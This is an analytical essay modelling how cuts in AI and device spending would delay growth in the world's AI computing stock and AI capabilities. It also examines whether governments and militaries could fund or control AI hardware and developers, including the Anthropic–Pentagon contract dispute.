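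The baseline assumes that computing sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49, so spending grows by a factor of 2.5/1.49, or about 1.68. If today's stock of computing is 1, last year's purchases supplied 0.6 of it and next year's will add 1.5.

### Three contractions

In case A, households stop buying devices but AI companies keep spending as planned. Chipmakers lose phone and PC customers, new nodes arrive more slowly, and price-performance grows by 30% a year instead of 49%. The 30% rate is a harsh assumption, since after five years a dollar would buy half as much computing as in the baseline, whereas a half-empty fab would add less than 2% to the price of an accelerator. The slower growth therefore mostly represents delays in new technology.

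In Case B, only AI spending slumps. It falls to half of last year's level and stays there, while chips keep improving at the normal rate. Case C combines Cases A and B.

In case B, purchases add 0.3 × 1.49 = 0.45 to the stock in the first year, 0.3 × 1.49² = 0.67 in the second, and so on. The table shows the resulting stocks.

| Years from now | Baseline | A: device slump | B: AI spending halves | C: both |
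|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 25.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 97.7 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

The delay is the time since the baseline passed the same level:

D = t − ln(S)/ln(2.5)

After five years of case B, the stock is 6.8. The baseline reaches that level in ln(6.8)/ln(2.5), or about 2.1 years, so the contraction causes a delay of about 2.9 years.

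| Case | Delay after two years | Delay after five years |
|---|---|---|
| A: device slump | 2.5 months | 7.6 months |
| B: AI spending halves | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |
| C: both | 1.3 years | 3.4 years |

AI companies' own spending matters far more than device sales. Even after AI spending has halved, losing device buyers as well adds only about five months over five years.

The stock of computing keeps growing in all of these cases. In case B it grows almost sevenfold, because the same money buys better chips each year. But a tenfold increase takes about six years in case B and nearly eight in case C, compared with two and a half in the baseline.

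### How deep and how long

The size of the spending cut matters less than one might expect. The next table shows cuts of different sizes to all AI spending, assuming price-performance keeps growing at 49%. The cuts include the 27% cut that hyperscalers might have to make after another dot-com crash, and a two-thirds cut like Google's in 2009.

| AI spending | Delay after two years | Delay after five years |
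|---|---|---|
| Stays at last year's level | 0.7 years | 2.2 years |
| Falls 27% | 0.9 years | 2.5 years |
| Falls by half | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Falls by two-thirds | 1.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Falls 90% | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |

Most of the 2.9-year delay in case B occurs because spending stops growing. If AI companies spent the same amount every year, the delay would still be 2.2 years.

How much of the damage lasts depends on how spending recovers. Suppose spending halves for two years. If it then returns to where it would have been without the slump, the stock is only two to three weeks behind after five years, because the latest purchases far outweigh all the earlier ones. If spending instead resumes its old growth rate from the lower level, the stock is still 1.8 years behind. Past chip slumps ended with a strong rebound in orders, so they are better evidence about the first case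 than the second.

### Retirements and other assumptions

Chips eventually fail or become too expensive to run. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its estimates because AI hardware generally lasts several years and the effect is small while sales grow fast. It finds that older generations of Nvidia chips typically supply less than half of the total computing power of Nvidia chips about four years after their introduction, even if every chip keeps working.

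With a six-year chip life, the five-year delay in case B rises only from 2.9 to 3.0 years. The table shows the effects of a four-year life and several other changes. The higher baseline comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which estimates that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

| Assumption changed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 years | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
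| Chips last four years | 0.7 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Price-performance normally grows 40% a year | 0.3 years | 3.1 years | 3.4 years |
| Baseline stock grows 3.3 times a year | 0.5 years | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |
| Baseline spending grows only 20% a year | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because the original baseline could not last five years. The four hyperscalers plan roughly $730 billion of capital spending, which already exceeds their operating cash flow. At the baseline's growth rate of 68% a year, that spending would be 13 times as large after five years, reaching $9.7 trillion, or nearly a third of current annual US GDP.

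Growth in AI computing will therefore probably slow even if the economy does well. Compared with that slower baseline, halving AI spending causes a delay of about two years rather than three.

### From computing to capability

A three-year delay in computing may delay what AI can do by more or less than three years. Most published attempts to connect the two use a measure called the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For software tasks, this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

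Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to that trend if computing grew more slowly. In their model, capability depends on C, the computing used for training, multiplied by A, the quality of the methods. Better methods come from experiments, which also need computing. Ideas may get harder to find as methods improve, so computing for experiments has to keep growing to sustain the same rate of progress. Once growth settles down, the growth rates are linked by

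g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × g_C

where g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon and g_C that of computing. γ measures how much extra training helps when methods stay the same, and λ/β measures how much growth in experiments improves methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. On these numbers, almost half of the benefit of more computing comes through better methods.

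The equation implies that if computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. If the model also includes human researchers, and their numbers keep growing as before, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

If AI developers' computing grows in step with the world's, this proportionality means that the delays in the stock model apply equally to the time horizon. In case B, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 17. Over five years the horizon would grow 12-fold, compared with 380-fold in the baseline.

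The evidence for the relationship is thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because methods stay roughly constant within each family. Time horizon rose with training computing at a similar rate in both, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, probably in part because of how the developers trained them. If the levelling off is real, slower growth in computing would do more harm than the simple equation implies.

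The paper also applies the model to OpenAI's own spending plans from September 2025, under which computing growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown begins. OpenAI has since changed its plans, so the size of the delays is more useful than the dates.

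Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, are more optimistic. They expect limits on computing to slow the trend somewhat, but think developers will partly compensate by investing more in better methods. They also expect AI to do a substantial share of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. The disagreement is about what holds research back. More staff or capable AI agents can replace some of the missing chips if researchers lack good ideas or time, but far fewer if they mainly lack computing for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

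The stock model treats spending as an assumption. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, lets investment respond to economic conditions and includes the costs of adjusting it quickly. Such a model is better suited to studying a feedback that the three cases ignore, in which slower AI progress could give investors less reason to spend, which would slow progress further. It could also show whether automation would save companies enough money to give them a reason to keep buying chips in a recession.

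The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to estimate how much effective computing an "Automated Coder" would need. Effective computing is physical computing multiplied by the quality of methods, and an Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a model with such a threshold, the effect of a contraction depends heavily on when it begins. A contraction that begins before the threshold is reached delays AI's help with research, while a later one leaves developers with fewer new chips but much more capable researchers.

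### Better methods with fewer chips

Algorithmic progress would slow in a contraction, but it wouldn't stop at once. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods have been multiplying the value of training compute by about 3.5 each year, with a wide 95% range of roughly 1.9 to 37.

Suppose all growth in computing stopped, developers kept running the same number of experiments each year, and each doubling in the quality of methods made the next percentage gain twice as hard to find. If methods had been improving 3.5-fold a year, they would then improve about 2.3-fold in the first year but only 1.2-fold in the fifth. Over five years, the total gain would be about sevenfold, compared with more than 500-fold at the old rate. Developers would still have noticeably better models after five years, though most of the improvement would come early.

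This lag makes the first months of a contraction milder than the proportional equation implies. Whitfill and colleagues expect the lag to fade within months when computing is growing quickly, and somewhat more slowly in a slowdown.

Scarcity would also change which research is worthwhile. A developer that can buy 2.5 times as much computing next year may not find it worth spending months to make a model 20% cheaper to run. If its budget is frozen, that saving is equivalent to having 25% more chips for running the model. Efficiency research might therefore shrink less than the large experiments that test new kinds of training. However, moving researchers to efficiency work could make existing capabilities cheaper without producing new ones.

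Those capabilities are already getting cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. If the computing a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7 must come from better methods, smaller models and lower profit margins. AI could therefore keep spreading through the economy during a contraction even if the best models improved slowly.

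### Who gets the existing chips

A frontier developer can increase its computing power even if the world's stock of AI computing doesn't grow, if it can take a larger share of that stock. Epoch AI reports that the top developers don't use most of the world's AI computing. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock, which tripled in 2025.

This cushions frontier AI for a year or two. If OpenAI kept growing fourfold a year during case B, it would need 16 times its present computing power after two years, while the world stock would only have doubled. It could do this only if it started with less than about 13% of the stock, and if it started near that share, it would end up with almost all of the stock.

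Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research. Doubling the computing available for research would make up for about nine months of baseline growth, but a developer can only do this once or twice. At present it would also mean turning away paying customers. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A contraction that lowered this demand would free chips for research but also reduce the income that pays for it.

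If an AI developer fails, its chips usually remain usable. Suppose three developers each have a third of the computing, one fails, and the other two divide its chips equally. Each would then have 50% more computing, an increase that would take about five months at the baseline growth rate. The two remaining developers would also stop duplicating the failed company's work. But some of its knowledge would be lost if its researchers left the field, and creditors might keep the chips idle for months while they argued over who owned them.

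### Cheaper chips in a slump

Prices in the stock model don't react to falling demand, but sellers would probably cut them. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it could halve its prices and still sell chips for about twice what they cost to make. If the price of every AI chip halved, companies that halved their spending would buy as many chips as before, and the five-year delay in case B would fall from 2.9 to 2.2 years.

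Nvidia would have a strong reason to discount its chips because it has promised to buy so much from its suppliers. Customers could also switch to cheaper designs. Epoch AI notes that some custom chips, such as Google's TPU v6e, offer more performance per dollar than the average purchase because Nvidia's margins are relatively high. This switch has already begun. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments in a single quarter.

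However, the gains from price cuts would end once Nvidia's margin fell to an ordinary level. Any further gains would have to come from better chips, and Nvidia would have less profit to spend on designing them.

In case A, a slump in device sales might speed up AI's growth for a while by freeing memory wafers for HBM. Spare processor wafers would probably help much less. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI chip production in 2025 was limited by advanced packaging and HBM, not by the supply of processors.

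Electricity and buildings would probably become easier to get as well. Hyperscalers have signed long leases for data centres that aren't finished yet, and a company that no longer needed its space might rent it out cheaply. Filling these data centres would still require buying new chips, so money could replace electricity as the bottleneck.

Raw computing power also understates what newer chips can do. In the year that the stock grew 2.6 times, Li estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, largely because newer chips are better at moving data as well as calculating. A pause in buying could therefore hold back the use of AI agents more than the stock model suggests.

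### AI that speeds up its own research

The largest uncertainty is whether AI can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. Halving the computing time needed to reach a result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this directly with eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

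The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If this trend applied to all the computing that frontier developers use for experiments, it would matter more than any of the cases above. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if efficiency doubles every three months with or without a contraction, the five-year delay in case B shrinks from 2.9 years to about 1.2. With the older 14-month doubling time, it shrinks to 2.2 years.

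There are good reasons to expect less. The models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. The tasks come with a quick, reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although the sample was too small to be sure of the effect. Their tasks also run on one chip, while frontier developers use many thousands at once.

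The models mostly succeeded by tuning and combining known methods. An AI reviewer found no component new to the research literature in 540 of their final submissions, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this doesn't show that people would have done better on these tasks. But it leaves open whether AI can supply the new ideas a long contraction might require.

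TasteVal doesn't test the separate skill of choosing which problems to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work that researchers published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Efficiency also depends on how capable the models are, and they become more capable partly by using more computing. Jaffe and Sherburn find that since December 2025 efficiency has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. If a contraction slows the rise in capability, it slows the gain in efficiency too. In the simplest version of this loop, both slow in proportion to computing, and the delay in case B goes back to 2.9 years.

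The exception is a self-sustaining loop, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this cannot happen. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the possibility using a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham's group had estimated that AI's effect on research was too weak to sustain the loop, but had left out AI's skill at choosing experiments. With that skill included, the loop sustains itself across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham's group considers plausible, but only if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

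Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Project's model. This raised the estimated chance that better experimental judgment alone would produce ever faster progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median arrival of superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculations assume that TasteVal's trend holds in frontier research, and Jaffe and Sherburn call them naive extrapolations. Still, the results show why a contraction beginning in 2027 could have a very different effect from one beginning in 2030.

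### What it would take to stop

The physical stock of computing stops growing when purchases only replace the chips that owners retire. If chips last six years, all of today's stock will be gone after six years, so purchases over that time must add at least as much computing to keep the stock from shrinking. The table shows how far AI spending would have to fall, and stay down, for the stock to be no larger at the end of that period than it is now.

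| Yearly growth in price-performance | Fall in AI spending that stops growth |
|---|---|
| 49% | 95% |
| 30% | 90% |
| None | 72% |

Halving AI spending isn't nearly enough, even if chips stop improving. The falls in the table are also deeper than the roughly 60% drop in chip-making equipment sales during the dot-com slump and the financial crisis.

But a fall in spending would also slow gains in price-performance. If AI companies cut their orders by 80%, TSMC and the memory makers would lose much of the income that pays for new nodes, and Nvidia would have less to spend on new designs. Device buyers would then matter far more than in case A, because they would be the main customers left to pay for better chips. If they had stopped buying too, chips might barely improve, and an 80% cut would be enough to shrink the stock.

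A lasting stall in frontier AI would therefore require deep cuts by AI companies, weak demand for devices, several years without a recovery, and AI research that still depends on more computing. If only device sales collapse, progress is delayed by months. If AI spending stops growing or halves, a five-year contraction delays progress by two or three years, though frontier developers can avoid part of that delay by taking over other companies' chips. Governments could also keep spending above the levels in the table by buying chips.

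## Whether states and militaries could take over the funding

In the early 1960s, the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American companies sold. These forerunners of modern chips put many components on one piece of silicon. Military and space budgets supported the new industry for only a few years, until commercial customers began buying far more.

### The government as first customer

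Texas Instruments demonstrated a working integrated circuit in 1958, and Fairchild soon found a practical way to manufacture them. Commercial customers were sceptical, and IBM, the chip industry's largest private customer, left integrated circuits out of its new System/360 computers. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, credits two public decisions with moving the circuits into large-scale production. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. Apollo needed about 200,000 circuits from Fairchild, according to the Computer History Museum.

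| Year | Integrated circuits sold | Government share | Government share of all semiconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | 39% |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | 35% |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | 28% |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | 28% |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | 27% |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | 27% |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | 25% |

The government's spending on integrated circuits rose almost thirtyfold over these years, even as its share of the market fell. The economist John Tilton calculated that the circuits' average price dropped from $50 to $2.33, so ordinary businesses could afford them. Government contracts helped lower the price by giving manufacturers practice and advance payment. The military also insisted on having more than one supplier, so companies had to share what they knew.

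Government money also drew in private money. Robert Noyce estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of public spending had led to about $100 million of research and development. He ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, so he was well informed but not impartial.

The armed services were better at buying integrated circuits than at choosing which research would produce them. The Army, Navy and Air Force each funded a different way to shrink electronics, but none of these approaches produced the integrated circuit. The Army alone spent $26 million on its approach. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built his circuit without government funding, though he knew the military would want one.

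By 1973 the government accounted for only 6% of US semiconductor sales. It spent $201 million that year, down from $258 million in 1960, while the whole market grew more than sixfold.

### What a small customer can demand

Chipmakers had good reasons to neglect the military once they had other customers. Slomovic explains that the military wanted chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, and expected suppliers to keep making each chip for as long as the weapon that used it stayed in service. By the late 1970s, military systems were falling behind the best commercial electronics.

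The Pentagon responded in 1979 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme. It planned to spend about $200 million, but the cost rose to around $1 billion. The Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) reported that VHSIC used nearly all of the Pentagon's money for silicon research in the 1980s.

VHSIC's contractors made faster chips, but managers of weapons programmes were reluctant to use them. By 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving them. The Pentagon also restricted commercial use because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy the technology. Contractors had invested about $300 million of their own money and wanted to sell to the much larger civilian market. Intel refused to take part and was soon making a processor with more than a million transistors and finer features than VHSIC's first chips.

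SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers founded in 1987, fitted better with what companies already wanted. The government paid about $100 million a year and the members matched it, mostly to improve manufacturing equipment. *Who's Up in the Chip Wars?* (Mehuron, 1996) cites SEMATECH figures showing that US chipmakers' share of the world market rose from a low in 1988 to more than 43% in 1995. A strong yen, a trade agreement with Japan and Intel's success with PC processors also helped, so SEMATECH's contribution is hard to isolate. Irwin and Klenow found that its members reduced their total research spending, perhaps because they were duplicating less work.

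In 2004 the Pentagon began paying IBM for guaranteed access to a secure, advanced fab, an arrangement known as a trusted foundry. IBM was losing money on chips, and in 2015 it paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over the business. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge manufacturing processes in 2018. The Pentagon's orders were far too small to fund the next generation of them.

### Public budgets beside AI budgets

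Governments are now small customers for AI hardware too, but their total budgets are large enough to change that. The table compares yearly spending with each country's GDP. Nvidia's figure is its data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026 multiplied by four.

| Spending | Amount per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | about $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | about $3 billion | 0.4% |
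| US CHIPS Act manufacturing grants, over five years | about $8 billion | 0.03% |
| Pentagon request for AI and autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 0.04% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | $430 billion | 1.3% |
| Four hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 | $730 billion | 2.3% |
| US defence, fiscal 2026 | about $1 trillion | 3% |
| China's official defence budget, 2026 | about $275 billion | 1.3% |

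The two company rows overstate the burden on the US economy, because Nvidia sells worldwide and hyperscalers build in many countries. The hyperscalers alone are still spending almost six times the share of GDP that Apollo did at its peak.

President Trump has proposed a defence budget of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. The increase of about $500 billion would exceed Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales, so the US government could at least consider spending on this scale. But more than half of the existing defence budget goes on pay, operations and maintenance, and the armed services have many other uses for new money.

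### What a government could afford

A state could take over funding the whole build-out only in something like a major war. The hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 equals about a tenth of all US federal spending. If they halved their spending, the government would need $365 billion a year to replace the other half. As a share of GDP, that is nearly three times the Apollo program's peak.

One leading project is much more affordable. Spending 0.4% of today's US GDP would provide about $130 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI plans to spend on computing in an average year. A programme that size would also give the government more influence as other buyers withdrew. Its share of total spending would be

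s = G/(G + (1 − d)P)

where G is government spending, P is private spending before the slump and d is the proportion by which private spending falls. With G at $130 billion and P at $730 billion, the result is:

| Fall in private spending | Government's share of the total |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 35% |
| 90% | 64% |

Private spending would have to fall by 82% before such a programme supplied half the money. In an ordinary slump, the government would become one of the largest customers but wouldn't dominate the market as it did in 1962.

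Preventing the world's stock of AI computing from shrinking would cost less than replacing the lost investment. In the stock model, it would take 5% of normal spending if chips kept improving at their usual rate, or 28% if they stopped improving. Based on the hyperscalers' planned spending, those shares are about $37 billion and $204 billion a year. The true cost would probably be closer to the higher figure, because chips would improve slowly without private buyers.

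Buying existing data centres would be cheaper still. The telecoms company Global Crossing reported assets of $22.4 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean state-owned company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million the following year. If AI data centres also sold for a small fraction of their cost, a government could acquire a large amount of computing without spending on the scale of the Apollo programme. It could also afford to run them. At $70 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $600 million a year, while building and equipping one costs tens of billions of dollars. However, the accelerators would be out of date within a few years, so the bargain would not last.

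### Ways to gain control with money

The simplest route is procurement, in which a government buys chips or AI services and attaches conditions, since this needs only an approved budget and a contract. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed making the Pentagon set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A company that doesn't need the sale can still refuse such conditions.

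Subsidies give governments some influence over where companies build. The chip shortage of 2021 and worries about relying on Taiwan led Congress to pass the CHIPS Act in 2022. It provided $39 billion for manufacturing and restricted how much recipients could expand in China. Congress has since raised a separate tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. The credit is a percentage of what companies invest, so it would pay out less in a slump unless the government made it more generous.

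When a subsidised company gets into trouble, the government may ask for shares. In August 2025, the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of public money promised to Intel, mostly CHIPS Act grants, into a 9.9% stake. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It can buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry. That option discourages a sale but gives officials little say in how Intel runs its fabs.

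In June 2026 Trump said the government might also take stakes in the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted to go further. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks the following month. A 5% stake would be worth about $42 billion at OpenAI's February valuation, but donating it would transfer ownership without giving OpenAI any money for chips.

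Loan guarantees could support much more construction for the same public cost. The government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. If it guaranteed $100 billion of data-centre loans, borrowers defaulted on $20 billion and it recovered half of that, it would lose $10 billion. It could also end up owning some of the data centres.

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" loans for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the comment. Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a bailout. The same month, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft with electricity. Public credit can therefore support AI by financing its power supply, even when officials refuse to guarantee loans for chips.

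### Ways to compel a company

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president broader powers. The government can require companies to accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. It can also make loans and purchases to expand supply, and protect companies from antitrust law when they cooperate at its request. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have interpreted "national defense" so broadly that the law now serves general economic policy.

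Presidents can use the Defense Production Act in peacetime. The Biden administration relied on it to make AI developers report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later. In June 2026, the Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi said he wanted to use the Act to let companies work together on supply-chain problems, or "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

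In a shortage, the Defense Production Act could put the Pentagon ahead of hyperscalers in Nvidia's queue. It would be less useful in a slump, when chips would be plentiful but money short, and Congress would still have to provide the money. It also can't directly compel TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

Export controls are another form of pressure. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, has vowed to use them and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A company that relies on foreign customers could lose much of its income to such controls, even if the government owns no stake in the company.

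Nationalisation would be the most far-reaching option, and in the US it would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners, which would be expensive while share prices were high but would cost far less for a bankrupt developer. Even after its recent fall, Nvidia was worth more than a tenth of US GDP.

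Supporters of nationalizing AI companies include Ackerman, who compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution prompts similar calls.

No Western government has nationalised a frontier developer, but the Netherlands took emergency powers over a chipmaker in September 2025. It used a 1952 law to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen, because it feared that production and knowledge would leave Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's packaging plants in China, which threatened carmakers with shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. AI hardware has an even more international supply chain, so a government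 that seized one company would still depend on suppliers abroad.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to relax its contract terms, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Anthropic had little financial need to agree. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*) and to declare it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the second implied that it was a danger to it.

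Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded the company rather than compelling it to comply. Courts have therefore not tested whether the Act can force a developer to remove limits from its product. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). Lin blocked the government's wider campaign against Anthropic, including orders for other agencies to cut ties with the company, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

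The other case concerned a narrower designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also concluded that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulating AI.

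That designation still stands. It bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, and lawyers at Blank Rome told contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

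Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its Pentagon contract, signed in 2025, was worth up to $200 million, less than two days of its current revenue. The designation puts more than that at risk, because contractors are also customers, but Anthropic's sales kept growing during the dispute. A developer that had lost most of its business customers in a slump and relied on the government for half its income would be in a much weaker position. Besides paying for chips, commercial demand gives AI developers some freedom to turn governments down.

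### China as a test of state finance

China has used public money to build a chip industry for more than a decade. Its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, has raised money three times.

| Year | Money raised |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The total is about $95 billion, which the four US hyperscalers spend in less than seven weeks. It understates public support, because local governments, state banks and tax breaks have also contributed. In 2025 Bank of America estimated that China's capital spending on AI could reach 700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion, or about 57%, coming from government.

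Consumers still matter a great deal to hardware makers. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, earned about 80% of its revenue from chips for phones, computers and other consumer electronics in the third quarter of 2025. Its capital spending that year was about $8.1 billion on revenue of $9.3 billion, a much larger share than TSMC spends. SMIC's sales alone could not have funded expansion at that rate, but they kept its fabs busy and paid most of its running costs.

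Huawei designs China's best-known AI accelerators, and its consumer division brought in 39% of its revenue in 2024. The company spent 180 billion yuan on research that year. At that rate, it spends more in two years than the Big Fund's third round. Chinese manufacturers, like TSMC, first used their advanced processes for phone chips. Huawei returned to advanced phones in 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which has also made Huawei's accelerators with the same generation of technology.

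Internet companies are another source of demand. Alibaba, which earns much of its money from online shopping, promised in 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is also more than the Big Fund's third round. Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which steers some of this money to Huawei and other domestic suppliers without putting it through the state budget.

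A Chinese consumer slump would therefore hurt SMIC more than a similar slump would hurt TSMC, but the government could easily cover the loss. Replacing all of SMIC's consumer revenue would cost about $7.5 billion a year, less than 3% of China's official defence budget.

Money has been less effective at solving technical problems. SMIC can't buy ASML's EUV machines because of export controls, and it remains well behind TSMC. Public money has also gone to failures. A chip project in Wuhan collapsed after receiving billions of yuan, the state-backed group Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its debts, and in 2022 Chinese authorities opened corruption investigations into several people involved in running the Big Fund. China's experience suggests that a determined state can keep a chip industry alive through a slump, but needs more than money to keep it at the leading edge.

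### Companies and foreign funds with cash

Large cloud companies could rescue a weakened AI developer faster than a government could. They already know its technology, and they own shares in it or rent computing power to it. They also don't need an act of Congress. A cloud company that is owed money could accept shares instead. Regulators might normally object to a takeover, but US antitrust law is more lenient when the company being bought is close to failure and has no other credible buyer.

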